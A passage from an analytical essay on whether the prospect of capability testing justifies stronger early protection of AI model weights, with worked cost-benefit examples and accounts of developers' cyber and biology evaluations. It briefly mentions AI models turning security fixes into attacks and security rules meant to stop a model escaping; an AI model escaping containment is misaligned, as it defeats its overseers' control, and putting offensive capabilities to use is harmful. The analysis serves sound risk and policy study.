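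Targeted attacks need far less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A shortage of chips probably limits how much harm a thief can do at once more than it limits the harm from the thief's worst single act.

A thief's shortage of chips also eases with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year. A thief without enough chips can keep the file until they have enough, but by then other models may match the stolen one.

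### Can defenders adapt?

Defenders can reduce the harm by fixing whatever the model is good at attacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reports that more people and money went into patching after a run of serious software flaws in October 2026. Lambert took reports that emergency responders were strained as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

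Biology may be much worse. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take several years even in the best case. The danger from a theft might then hardly fade before an attack, and a later defence would not undo any deaths. It also matters less whether better models have come out since the theft, because a weapon made with the stolen one would still work.

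### How the loss can grow

People can learn to get more out of a stolen copy over time, even though it doesn't improve by itself. AISI says its tests probably slightly underestimate what open models can do, because its staff didn't look for the best way to prompt or set up each model. A thief could spend years doing that, using new techniques as researchers publish them. Fine-tuning can add harmful abilities as well as remove safeguards.

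Even repeating the same attempt helps an attacker. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in ten runs. On average it reached step 17 of 32, but in one run it completed the whole attack. Someone with the weights and enough chips could make a hundred attempts and keep the best. The simulation had no active defenders, however, and those on a real network might detect the early failures.

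The weights may also help a thief build better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. Better techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learns a new technique from the weights can keep using it after the stolen model is obsolete. But the same trend helps honest rivals catch up, since at that rate reproducing a model takes an eighth as much computing power after two years.

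The largest increase would come from an ability that nobody knew the model had. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, and they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. These discoveries prompted the National Security Agency's warning of 2 December.

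The affected systems may be very common. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Those two methods protect web traffic, online banking and card payments.

The weights of these models existed before anyone had found the weaknesses. If someone had copied them then, the developers would have lost a model of uncertain value and discovered later that it could help break widely used cryptography. The thief might have discovered this too. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have since tightened security around their most capable models, but this can't undo an earlier theft. There is no public evidence of such a theft. The companies are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries,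 so outsiders can't tell how long the weights had existed by then.

The same case shows how such a loss can shrink over time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, so someone else may find the same weaknesses without stealing anything. Once everyone has moved, an attacker gains much less from knowing about these weaknesses. But many organisations will take longer than the two AI companies, and messages recorded before the change will still have only the old protection.

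### How long does the harm have to last?

The total harm from a theft depends heavily on how fast the harm fades. Suppose a stolen model does 10 units of harm a month, and the developer discounts future harm at 1% a month, so that harm a month from now counts about 1% less than harm today. If the harm never ends, its present value is 10 ÷ 0.01, or 1,000 units.

Suppose instead that the harm halves every six months as rivals and defenders catch up. In continuous time, it declines at about 11.55% a month, and this rate is added to the discount rate. The present value is 10 ÷ (0.01 + 0.1155), or about 80 units. The numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two present values doesn't depend on the choice of 10.

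The lag of open models gives a similar answer. If the thief's advantage is constant until an open model catches up and zero afterwards, a three-month lead is worth about 30 units and a ten-month lead about 95.

This is a serious problem for the plain argument that the expected loss is large. In the first section's example, the harm was also 1,000 units, and security that cost 15 units prevented 20 units of expected harm. If the harm is only 80 units, the same security prevents 1.6 units of expected harm, which is too little to justify its cost.

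The irreversibility effect depends instead on how much harm remains when the developer has learned what the model can do and is ready to act. The developer could still prevent that harm if nobody had stolen the weights by then. The table shows this remaining harm for four versions of the example, valued at the date of the theft.

| How the harm develops | Total | Left after 1 month | Left after 6 months | Left after 24 months |
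|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fades | 1,000 | 990 | 942 | 787 |
| Halves every six months | 80 | 70 | 38 | 4 |
| Constant for eight months, then stops | 77 | 67 | 19 | 0 |
| Halves every six months, but a second ability is found after a year | 150 | 141 | 108 | 20 |

In the last row, the second ability adds another 10 units of harm a month from the day it is discovered. This added monthly harm also halves every six months, and the late discovery nearly doubles the total harm.

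If the tests take a month and the developer can respond at once, almost nine tenths of the harm is still to come, even if the harm halves every six months. The theft has then removed nearly everything that the test results could have helped to protect. If the developer needs two years to respond, only about a twentieth of the harm is still to come, and there is little reason to pay to keep the option open. Few responses need to take that long, though, since the developer could shut the model down.

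The 1974 result requires the harm from a theft to outlast the time the developer needs to learn about the model and respond, but the harm need not be permanent. With open models three to ten months behind, the harm will usually last long enough if the developer needs a few weeks to do both. If the developer needs a year, it often won't, unless the model turns out to have an ability that rivals are slow to match or defenders are slow to counter.

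## What will be learned about the model, and does protecting it slow the learning?

Quasi-option value is zero if the developer learns nothing before its next choice, or if nothing it could learn would change that choice. The precautionary claim therefore depends on how quickly and reliably developers find out what their models can do. In August 2026 OpenAI settled a question about one model's hacking ability in under four weeks. Anthropic's questions about biological weapons have remained open even after newer models replaced the ones in question.

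The claim also assumes that the learning will happen no matter how closely the developer guards the weights. Economists who study AI disagree about a similar assumption. In some of their models society learns about a technology's dangers by waiting, and in others it learns only by using the technology.

### Forecasts before training

Developers can predict roughly how good their next model will be, because scores on general indexes of ability have risen fairly steadily, but they are worse at predicting exceptions. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic's Opus models fell on the trend line of its own index, but Mythos was several months ahead of it. Mythos was also the model with the large jump in hacking ability, so the trend was least useful for predicting the model that developers most needed warning about.

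Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast that went wrong within two months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's middle guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March METR had put a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

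The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could have been barely better than the model before it, or it could already have passed the 40 hours that Cotra had given as a high guess for December. METR had too few hard tasks to narrow the range. Most of the tasks in its original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

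### Tests before release

Anthropic now reviews a model before its own staff start using it widely. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release, and thezvi reports that it consists mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier snapshots of the model, so when the finished weights first exist, the developer mainly knows what a less trained version could do. For Model 2, the unreleased model disclosed in August, Anthropic began with limited use in places with better controls.

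OpenAI's tests of its model Astra in August 2026 are the best-documented case of a developer resolving this sort of doubt. OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that after a few days of tests OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had this level of ability.

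On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model does meet the Critical threshold, the first that OpenAI has placed there. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in the model's training data. Its staff therefore built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

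The doubt lasted 25 days. If the harm from a theft halves every six months, about nine tenths of it would still have been ahead at that point, so the answer came early enough to be useful.

It also affected what OpenAI did. On 7 August, while the question was still open, the company said it was strengthening the encryption and other protection of its more capable models' weights. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules and delayed parts of the model's development and release. But Astra's weights existed before then, under the older protection. Quasi-option value is a reason for stronger protection in that earlier period, when OpenAI could expect test results but did not yet have them.

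### Discoveries in use

Some abilities are discovered only when people misuse a model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and attempts to develop weapons. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

This kind of learning is slow for the newest models. Only one of the cases, which was a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so these stronger models may have been misused in other cases that it didn't include. Either way, the published cases provide little information about the weights a thief would most want.

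### Where the tests run out

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. Anthropic's August report says that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", and that the company is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 as a result (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. It also rated the risk of new chemical and biological weapons as low, with what ai.rud.is describes as substantial uncertainty.

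The measures that still work can give conflicting results. On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test that required finding the causes of problems Anthropic's researchers had already solved, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The index suggests little progress, while the test suggests a substantial step towards automating research.

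Outside reviewers haven't resolved the uncertainty either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 report based its conclusion about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests were saturated. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much closer access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

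Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (METR, November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, but checking whether a research idea is good is much harder than checking automatically whether a program runs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI models, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. So developers can't yet rely on models to make up the shortage of good tests.

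Biology is probably the hardest case. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models had clearly approached a danger threshold but might not have crossed it. The models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a large trial of people doing real laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

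This is awkward for the precautionary claim, because biology is also where the harm from a theft may last longest. The option to respond stays valuable for years, but the developer may never get a result it can use to decide how to respond. A late result would still have some use, because finding that an old model was dangerous would provide some evidence about its successors.

### Would a result change anything?

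Even a clear result has no quasi-option value if the developer would ignore it or redefine the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

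The change may be justified, since the old wording was vague. But a developer that expects to move the threshold when a model reaches it has less to gain from testing. thezvi expects developers to work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. If so, test results still influence decisions, but less predictably than the written policies suggest.

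"We cannot rule it out" can also be a useful result, depending on how often testers would say the same of a harmless model. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a quick test fails to rule out danger for 90% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. A developer that gets this result should raise its estimate of the chance that its model is dangerous from 10% to only about 11%. If the test failed to rule out danger for just 20% of harmless models, the estimate would rise to 33%. Anthropic's quick biology tests now seem closer to the first case, whereas OpenAI's doubts about Astra led to a clear answer.

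### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives the standard economic argument for adopting AI slowly. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage in those sectors grows with the technology's power.

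Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at random at an average rate λ (lambda). Each year without a disaster is therefore mildly reassuring. If μ (mu) is the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous, it changes over time according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The key assumption is that λ does not depend on how many sectors have switched, so society learns just as quickly if it barely uses the technology. It should therefore start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as μ falls.

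In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly because the possible damage grows with it, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the long-run gains. Society is risk-neutral in this model, as the agency is in the 1974 papers, so the caution comes only from irreversibility and learning.

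The timescale of decades comes from the assumed rate of learning, and the equation also applies to tests that take weeks. If testers would need a month on average to find a dangerous ability, a month without finding one lowers μ from 20% to about 8%, and a second month to about 3%. If the tests are saturated, λ is close to zero, and a month without a finding provides almost no reassurance.

### Learning by doing

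In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption that society learns without using the technology, which he calls "lab learning". In his model, people discover harm only by adopting AI, and the more they adopt, the more likely they are to discover it.

The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and also does damage d if the technology is harmful. Since d is larger than b, nobody would want AI that they knew to be harmful. The probability of harm is μ, and δ (delta) is the discount factor. If society adopts AI fully in the first period, it finds out for certain whether AI is harmful. If it can also abandon AI at no cost, adoption is worth

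b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected net benefit in the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if AI turned out to be harmless. The total can be positive even if b − μd is negative, so it can be worth accepting an expected loss now in order to learn.

With invented values of b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a society that cannot learn should adopt AI only if μ is below 25%. If use is the only way to learn and society can reverse adoption, the limit rises to about 39%. If it adopts AI at μ = 30%, for instance, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. If a laboratory could answer the question in the meantime, society should wait, because it would get the same 0.63 without the loss.

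The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for four values of μ. The laboratory in the last two columns always finds any harm by the second period. The formulas in the propositions of Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come directly from maximising the expected value in his model.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
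|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column reproduces the irreversibility effect. At 20%, people who would otherwise adopt the technology fully should wait if they expect laboratory results. When adoption is irreversible but people learn only by use, the effect depends on how optimistic they are. At 20% they should hold back somewhat, while at 26% they should adopt a technology they would otherwise reject, because a limited trial is worth its risk.

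Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might matter. They made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity, and they note in their conclusion that early adoption may either increase the risks or help people learn.

### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. Information arrives as the scale increases and as time passes. The two sources can interact, since a later discovery may change what an earlier observation meant.

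A regulator wants to control a firm that may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and that may care less about the harm or gain more from success than society does. The policy that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator forbids the firm to scale up the technology further than the regulator itself would, given what it knows at the time, and raises the limit as reassuring evidence arrives.

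The firm is free to go more slowly. This helps society, because a firm that has more to gain from scaling up will hold back only if it has a good reason, such as private evidence of danger. Holding back also keeps open the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives this guarantee and is also one the regulator would still want to follow later. They leave open where the limit should be and how to enforce it.

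### Which model fits weight theft?

Gans's objection has limited force against securing weights, because a developer can guard a model closely and still test it. The irreversible event is the theft, from which the developer learns nothing about the model. By contrast, when schools adopt AI or companies drill for oil, the risky step itself produces the information. The developer's tests are a form of lab learning, and Gans too finds that irreversibility favours delay or makes no difference in that case.

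Gans points out that laboratory tests can show a product's direct effects but often miss effects that depend on how millions of people respond, such as how chatbots affect students' motivation. Those effects matter for regulating AI in general, but they matter less for theft, where the main worries are hacking and weapons, and testers can at least try to measure a model's abilities in those areas directly.

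Training is closer to learning by doing. A developer can't fully test a model that doesn't exist yet, and each step of training produces both information and a more valuable target. A speed limit makes more sense here. OpenAI set itself something similar in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It restarted a large run on 28 August. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result concerns a limit that a regulator imposes on a firm with different interests, so it doesn't show that a developer will choose the right limit for itself.

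### When security does slow the learning

Strong security can delay tests by making it harder for researchers to work with the model. The delay makes the security less valuable because it gives thieves more time to steal the model before the results arrive. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of success each month and the tests take one month. If stronger security halves the monthly risk but doubles the length of the tests, the chance of a theft before the results is still about 2%. If it lengthens the tests by only a tenth, the chance falls to 1.1%.

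OpenAI's experience suggests that new security rules cause real but manageable delays. Eleven days after it announced its doubts about Astra, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because they did not meet the rules. The company said the work had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research. But it moved safety work to the new systems first, and it answered the question about hacking two weeks later. Many of the rules were meant to stop the model from escaping rather than to prevent theft, so this case is only a rough guide to the burden of protecting weights.

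Protection and testing were also meant to go together under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced. The company would continue its capability tests while it upgraded its safeguards, and in May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them.

Gans's objection has more force in three situations.

- **Deployment.** Customers can use a model without receiving its weights, so security need not prevent a release. But serving many customers may require copies at many computing sites, which gives thieves more places to attack. A developer that keeps its weights at one or two sites may have to limit how many people use the model, and it will then learn less from use.
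- **Outside testers.** They can usually send the model tasks over a secure connection. Some tests require more, such as training the model further to see what a thief could get out of it, and a developer may be reluctant to allow that. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and to recommend security controls for testers running riskier evaluations.
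- **Research access.** The people who understand a model best are often those who work with it every day. If only a few of them can reach the weights, the developer may miss abilities that a larger group would have noticed by accident.

Secrecy can have a similar effect on everyone else. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but governments and other researchers could not check them properly.

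A developer can reduce how much security slows learning by building secure testing facilities before it needs them and giving testers priority in using them. Where it can't, it should subtract the value of the lost information from the benefit of the security. That loss is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of capping outgoing data, since caps barely affect tests run where the weights are stored, but it could outweigh the benefit of keeping a model away from outside testers altogether.

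### Ignorance that will not lift

People often cite uncertainty about AI as a reason for caution without asking whether that uncertainty will decline. The plain argument about expected loss doesn't depend on whether it will. In the first section's example, the stronger security was worth up to 20 units even if nobody ever learned what the model could do.

But if the developer will never learn more about the model, spending more than those 20 units to protect it isn't justified. If the security costs 25, only the prospect of results that the developer will act on could justify the extra 5. The developer shouldn't add anything for quasi-option value just because the model is especially mysterious.

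Poor tests can still strengthen the plain argument for caution. If a developer can no longer show that a model is safe, it may have to raise its estimate of the danger from, say, one in ten to one in five, and the same security is then worth up to 40 units. Anthropic's difficulty in testing for biological weapons risk mainly supports caution in this way. For hacking, OpenAI got a clear answer in 25 days, so there is also a quasi-option value to add to an appraisal that has ignored learning.

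Better tests would therefore increase the value of guarding a model until the results arrive. They would also shorten the wait, so the developer would pay for the extra protection for less time.

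## How much does the prospect of learning raise the best security level?

Nobody seems to have published a calculation of quasi-option value for the theft of model weights, so the model below is an illustration with invented numbers. In its main example, a developer that expects to find out whether its AI model is dangerous should be willing to pay about 13% more for early protection than one that expects to learn nothing. This difference is much smaller if a theft would be catastrophic, and much larger if the developer can't raise its security quickly.

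### The model step by step

The illustration has two periods, like Traeger's. The first is the pre-evaluation period, and the second is everything after the test results.

1. The developer chooses how well to guard the weights, without knowing how dangerous the model is.
2. A thief may steal the weights. The theft does harm D, and the developer stops paying for protection, because a second theft would add little.
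3. If nobody has stolen the weights, the developer either learns what D is or learns nothing.
4. The developer chooses its security again. A theft in this period also does harm D.

Suppose the early security costs c and leaves a chance p of theft in the first period. W is the expected later cost of a model that nobody has stolen yet, counting both the later spending on security and the expected harm from a later theft. The developer's total expected cost is

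c + p·E[D] + (1 − p)·W

Better early security lowers p by some amount q. This reduces expected harm by q·E[D], but it also raises by q the probability that the developer still has a model that it must keep guarding and may yet lose. If W is the expected cost of that guarding and possible loss, the improvement is worth q·(E[D] − W).

Learning affects only W. A developer that knows what its model can do will make better choices in the second period, so its later cost is lower. With Wᵖ for the later cost without learning and Wˡ for the later cost with it, the quasi-option value is Wᵖ − Wˡ. This is Traeger's definition with costs in place of benefits. Substituting it gives the main formula:

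Most worth paying early = q·(E[D] − Wᵖ + QOV)

The first two terms in the brackets are the plain argument about expected loss, and the last is what the prospect of learning adds.

The factor q has no counterpart in the dam example, because an agency that decides against building keeps its options open for certain. A developer that pays for better security only improves its chances of keeping its options open, so only part of the quasi-option value counts towards the price.

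### Choosing the numbers

In the base example, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case D is 1,000. Otherwise it is ordinary and D is 10, since a rival would still gain something from stealing it. Low security costs nothing extra and leaves a 20% chance of theft in each period. High security costs 15 per period and leaves a 2% chance, so q is 18 percentage points.

The theft probabilities are guesses that would be hard to improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so the guesses can't be based on past frequency. The lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a developer may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

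The cost of 15 covers lost work as well as money. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models. Developers could build them today with proven technology, but the facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response rather than general use.

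The harm D includes harm to everyone, so a company that considers only its own losses would use a smaller figure. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of the standard economic model of security spending that adds the costs to others. The best level of spending for society then depends on both the company's own losses and those costs.

Finally, the developer can drop high security after the first period and lose only the 15 it has already paid. This is partly realistic. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, point out that a company can dismiss extra security staff and sell equipment it no longer needs. But it can't recover all of its security spending in these ways, and the part it can't recover changes the result.

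Some specialists would object to using cost-benefit analysis here. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the method is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. One alternative is to test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably in most of them. These limits are a good reason not to read the model's results as forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which inputs make learning matter, which varying them helps to reveal.

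### The base example

The expected harm from a theft is 10% of 1,000 plus 90% of 10, or 109. The table shows the cost of each choice in the second period, including the expected harm from a theft.

| What the developer knows | Low security | High security | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 200 | 35 | High |
| The model is ordinary | 2 | 15.2 | Low |
| Nothing new | 21.8 | 17.18 | High |

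A developer that learns nothing chooses high security and has a later cost of 17.18. A developer that learns whether the model is dangerous has a later cost of 35 if it is and 2 if it is ordinary, for an expected cost of 5.30. The quasi-option value is the difference, 11.88.

Without learning, it is worth paying up to 0.18 × (109 − 17.18), or 16.5, for early security. The prospect of learning raises this limit by about 13%, to 0.18 × (109 − 17.18 + 11.88), or 18.7.

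The prospect of learning doesn't change the decision in this case. High security costs 15, so both developers should buy it from the start. Learning would change the decision only if the early price were between 16.5 and 18.7, or between 16.3 and 18.6 if the later price moved with the early one.

The range looks similarly narrow when measured by the probability that the model is dangerous. At a price of 15, a developer that expects to learn nothing should buy high security early if that probability is above 9.1%. For a developer that expects reliable results, the threshold is 7.9%. Few people could say confidently whether a new model is above or below either figure.

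The effect is small even though the tests are valuable, because most of their value doesn't depend on early protection. With high security from the start, learning lowers the developer's total expected cost from 34.0 to 22.4, a saving of 11.6. (This is slightly less than the quasi-option value, as Hanemann's bound requires.) With low security, there is still an 80% chance that the weights will be safe when the results arrive, so the developer already expects to gain 9.5 from the tests, and high security adds the remaining 2.1.

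Learning can also raise the most worth paying for security by no more than 25%, however large the harm and however well the developer responds. The quasi-option value can't exceed Wᵖ, because the later cost can't fall below zero, and Wᵖ can't exceed the cost of sticking with low security, which is 20% of the expected harm. The limit is therefore 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing the weights in the second period, the limit would be 100%. The prospect of learning matters more when a model with ordinary protection is unlikely to stay safe for long.

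### The smaller of two sums

Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give a more intuitive way to do the calculation. Their example is a policy to cut air pollution, which is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. They compare the choice a decision-maker would make now with the choice the same person would make knowing the exact number. The information is worth however much the second choice improves on the first, which is nothing if the two are the same.

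The same method works for model weights. A developer that learns nothing guards every model heavily, so learning changes its behaviour only when a model turns out to be ordinary. Relaxing security on an ordinary model saves 15 in spending but adds 1.8 in expected harm, for a net saving of 13.2. Since 90% of models are ordinary, learning saves an average of 11.88 per model.

Now suppose that a developer that learns nothing would choose low security. Only bad news would then be useful. Tightening security on a dangerous model costs 15 and prevents 180 of expected harm, for a net gain of 165. If μ is the chance that the model is dangerous, both cases fit in one formula:

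QOV = the smaller of (1 − μ) × 13.2 and μ × 165

The first sum is the expected saving from relaxing security for ordinary models, and the second is the expected gain from tightening it for dangerous ones. The developer gets only the smaller sum from learning, because even without learning it would have chosen the security level that secures the larger one.

As μ rises from zero, the second sum grows and the first shrinks. They are equal when μ is about 7.4%, where the quasi-option value reaches its maximum of 12.2. Tests are most useful at that point because a developer without the results would be indifferent between low and high security.

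The formula also limits the quasi-option value. Relaxing security can never save more than the security costs, so with two security levels, the quasi-option value is always below 15.

### Tests that make mistakes

Meteorologists have used much the same model for about a century. A council can pay to grit the roads, or save the money and risk accidents if ice forms. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses this kind of choice to calculate the value of an imperfect forecast as a share of the value of a perfect one. That share depends on the user as well as the forecast. For one set of five-day rain forecasts, some users could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts. Users for whom protection was very cheap or very expensive, compared with the loss it prevented, got no value because they did better by ignoring the forecast.

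Suppose a capability evaluation misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary ones. If it flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 44%, and the developer keeps security high. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 3.6%, and the developer relaxes it.

The developer now correctly relaxes security on 81% of all models, which saves an average of 10.69 across all models. But it also relaxes security on the 3% that are dangerous models the test missed, and it loses 165 on each, or an average of 4.95 across all models. The quasi-option value is the difference, 5.74, which is less than half of what a perfect test would give. The most that is worth paying early falls from 18.7 to 17.6, only 6% more than without any test.

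The developer loses 12.5 times as much by missing a dangerous model as by wrongly flagging an ordinary one. Developers should therefore prefer tests that err toward too many warnings, up to a point. If the test missed only 10% of dangerous models but wrongly flagged 30% of ordinary ones, the quasi-option value would rise to 6.67.

The next table varies the chance that the model is dangerous. The imperfect test is the first one, which misses 30% and wrongly flags 10%.

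| Chance of danger | QOV, perfect test | QOV, imperfect test | Most worth paying, no test | Most worth paying, perfect test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.65 | 0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 5% | 8.25 | 4.52 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 17% |
| 7.4% | 12.22 | 7.33 | 12.0 | 14.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 11.88 | 5.74 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 13% |
| 20% | 10.56 | 0 | 34.0 | 35.9 | 6% |
| 50% | 6.60 | 0 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 1% |

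At the point of indifference, the imperfect test has 60% of the value of a perfect one. This matches Richardson's result that a forecast's relative value peaks at that point, where it equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (here 70% minus 10%).

The zeros in the third column mark cases where the test result wouldn't change the developer's decision, so the test adds nothing to the case for guarding the weights early. If the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the developer would keep high security even after a clean result, because the test misses too many dangerous models. At 1%, the developer wouldn't tighten security even after a warning, because danger would still be too unlikely to justify it. The test is useful only if the initial chance of danger is between about 1.1% and 19.4%.

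This is a problem for the precautionary claim as people usually apply it. Those who worry most about a model tend to think it fairly likely to be dangerous and to distrust the tests. If they are right on both counts, quasi-option value gives them little or no extra reason for early security. They don't need an extra reason, because the plain argument already justifies paying 34 for early security at 20%, more than twice the price.

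### A much larger catastrophe

To see whether the prospect of learning matters more when more is at stake, suppose the theft of a dangerous model caused 100,000 units of harm instead of 1,000, with everything else as in the base example.

The quasi-option value is still 11.88, because the tests help only when the model turns out to be ordinary, and ordinary models are the same as before. Otherwise the developer guards the model heavily, as it would have done without learning anything. But the expected harm has risen to 10,009, and the most it is worth paying early has risen from 16.5 to about 1,763. Learning adds roughly 2 to that, or 0.1%.

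So the size of the catastrophe is a very strong reason for early security, but almost entirely because it raises the expected loss.

The result depends on the developer having only two responses. High security still leaves a 2% chance of a theft that would cost 100,000, an expected loss of 2,000, so a developer that knew its model was this dangerous would want to do more. Suppose it could also eliminate the risk by deleting the weights, or by withholding the model and keeping it somewhere no thief could reach. This costs 300, mostly because the developer gives up the use of the model.

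A developer that learns nothing wouldn't do this, because high security has an expected cost of only 215. A developer that learns the truth would do it for a dangerous model, cutting its cost from 2,015 to 300. The model is dangerous one time in ten, so the average saving is 171.5. Adding the 11.88 from relaxing security on ordinary models brings the quasi-option value to about 183, roughly 15 times its previous size. This still raises the most a developer should pay early by only about 1.9%.

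The option of a drastic response adds value only when a milder response isn't good enough. In the original base example, the option to delete the weights for 300 would have added nothing, because high security dealt with a dangerous model for 35.

A cheaper response also doesn't always make learning more valuable. If deleting the weights cost 100, a developer that learned nothing would delete every model as a precaution. The tests would then let it keep the ordinary models, and the quasi-option value would be about 88. As before, that value is largest when the developer would find the choice difficult without the results.

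### When security comes in small steps

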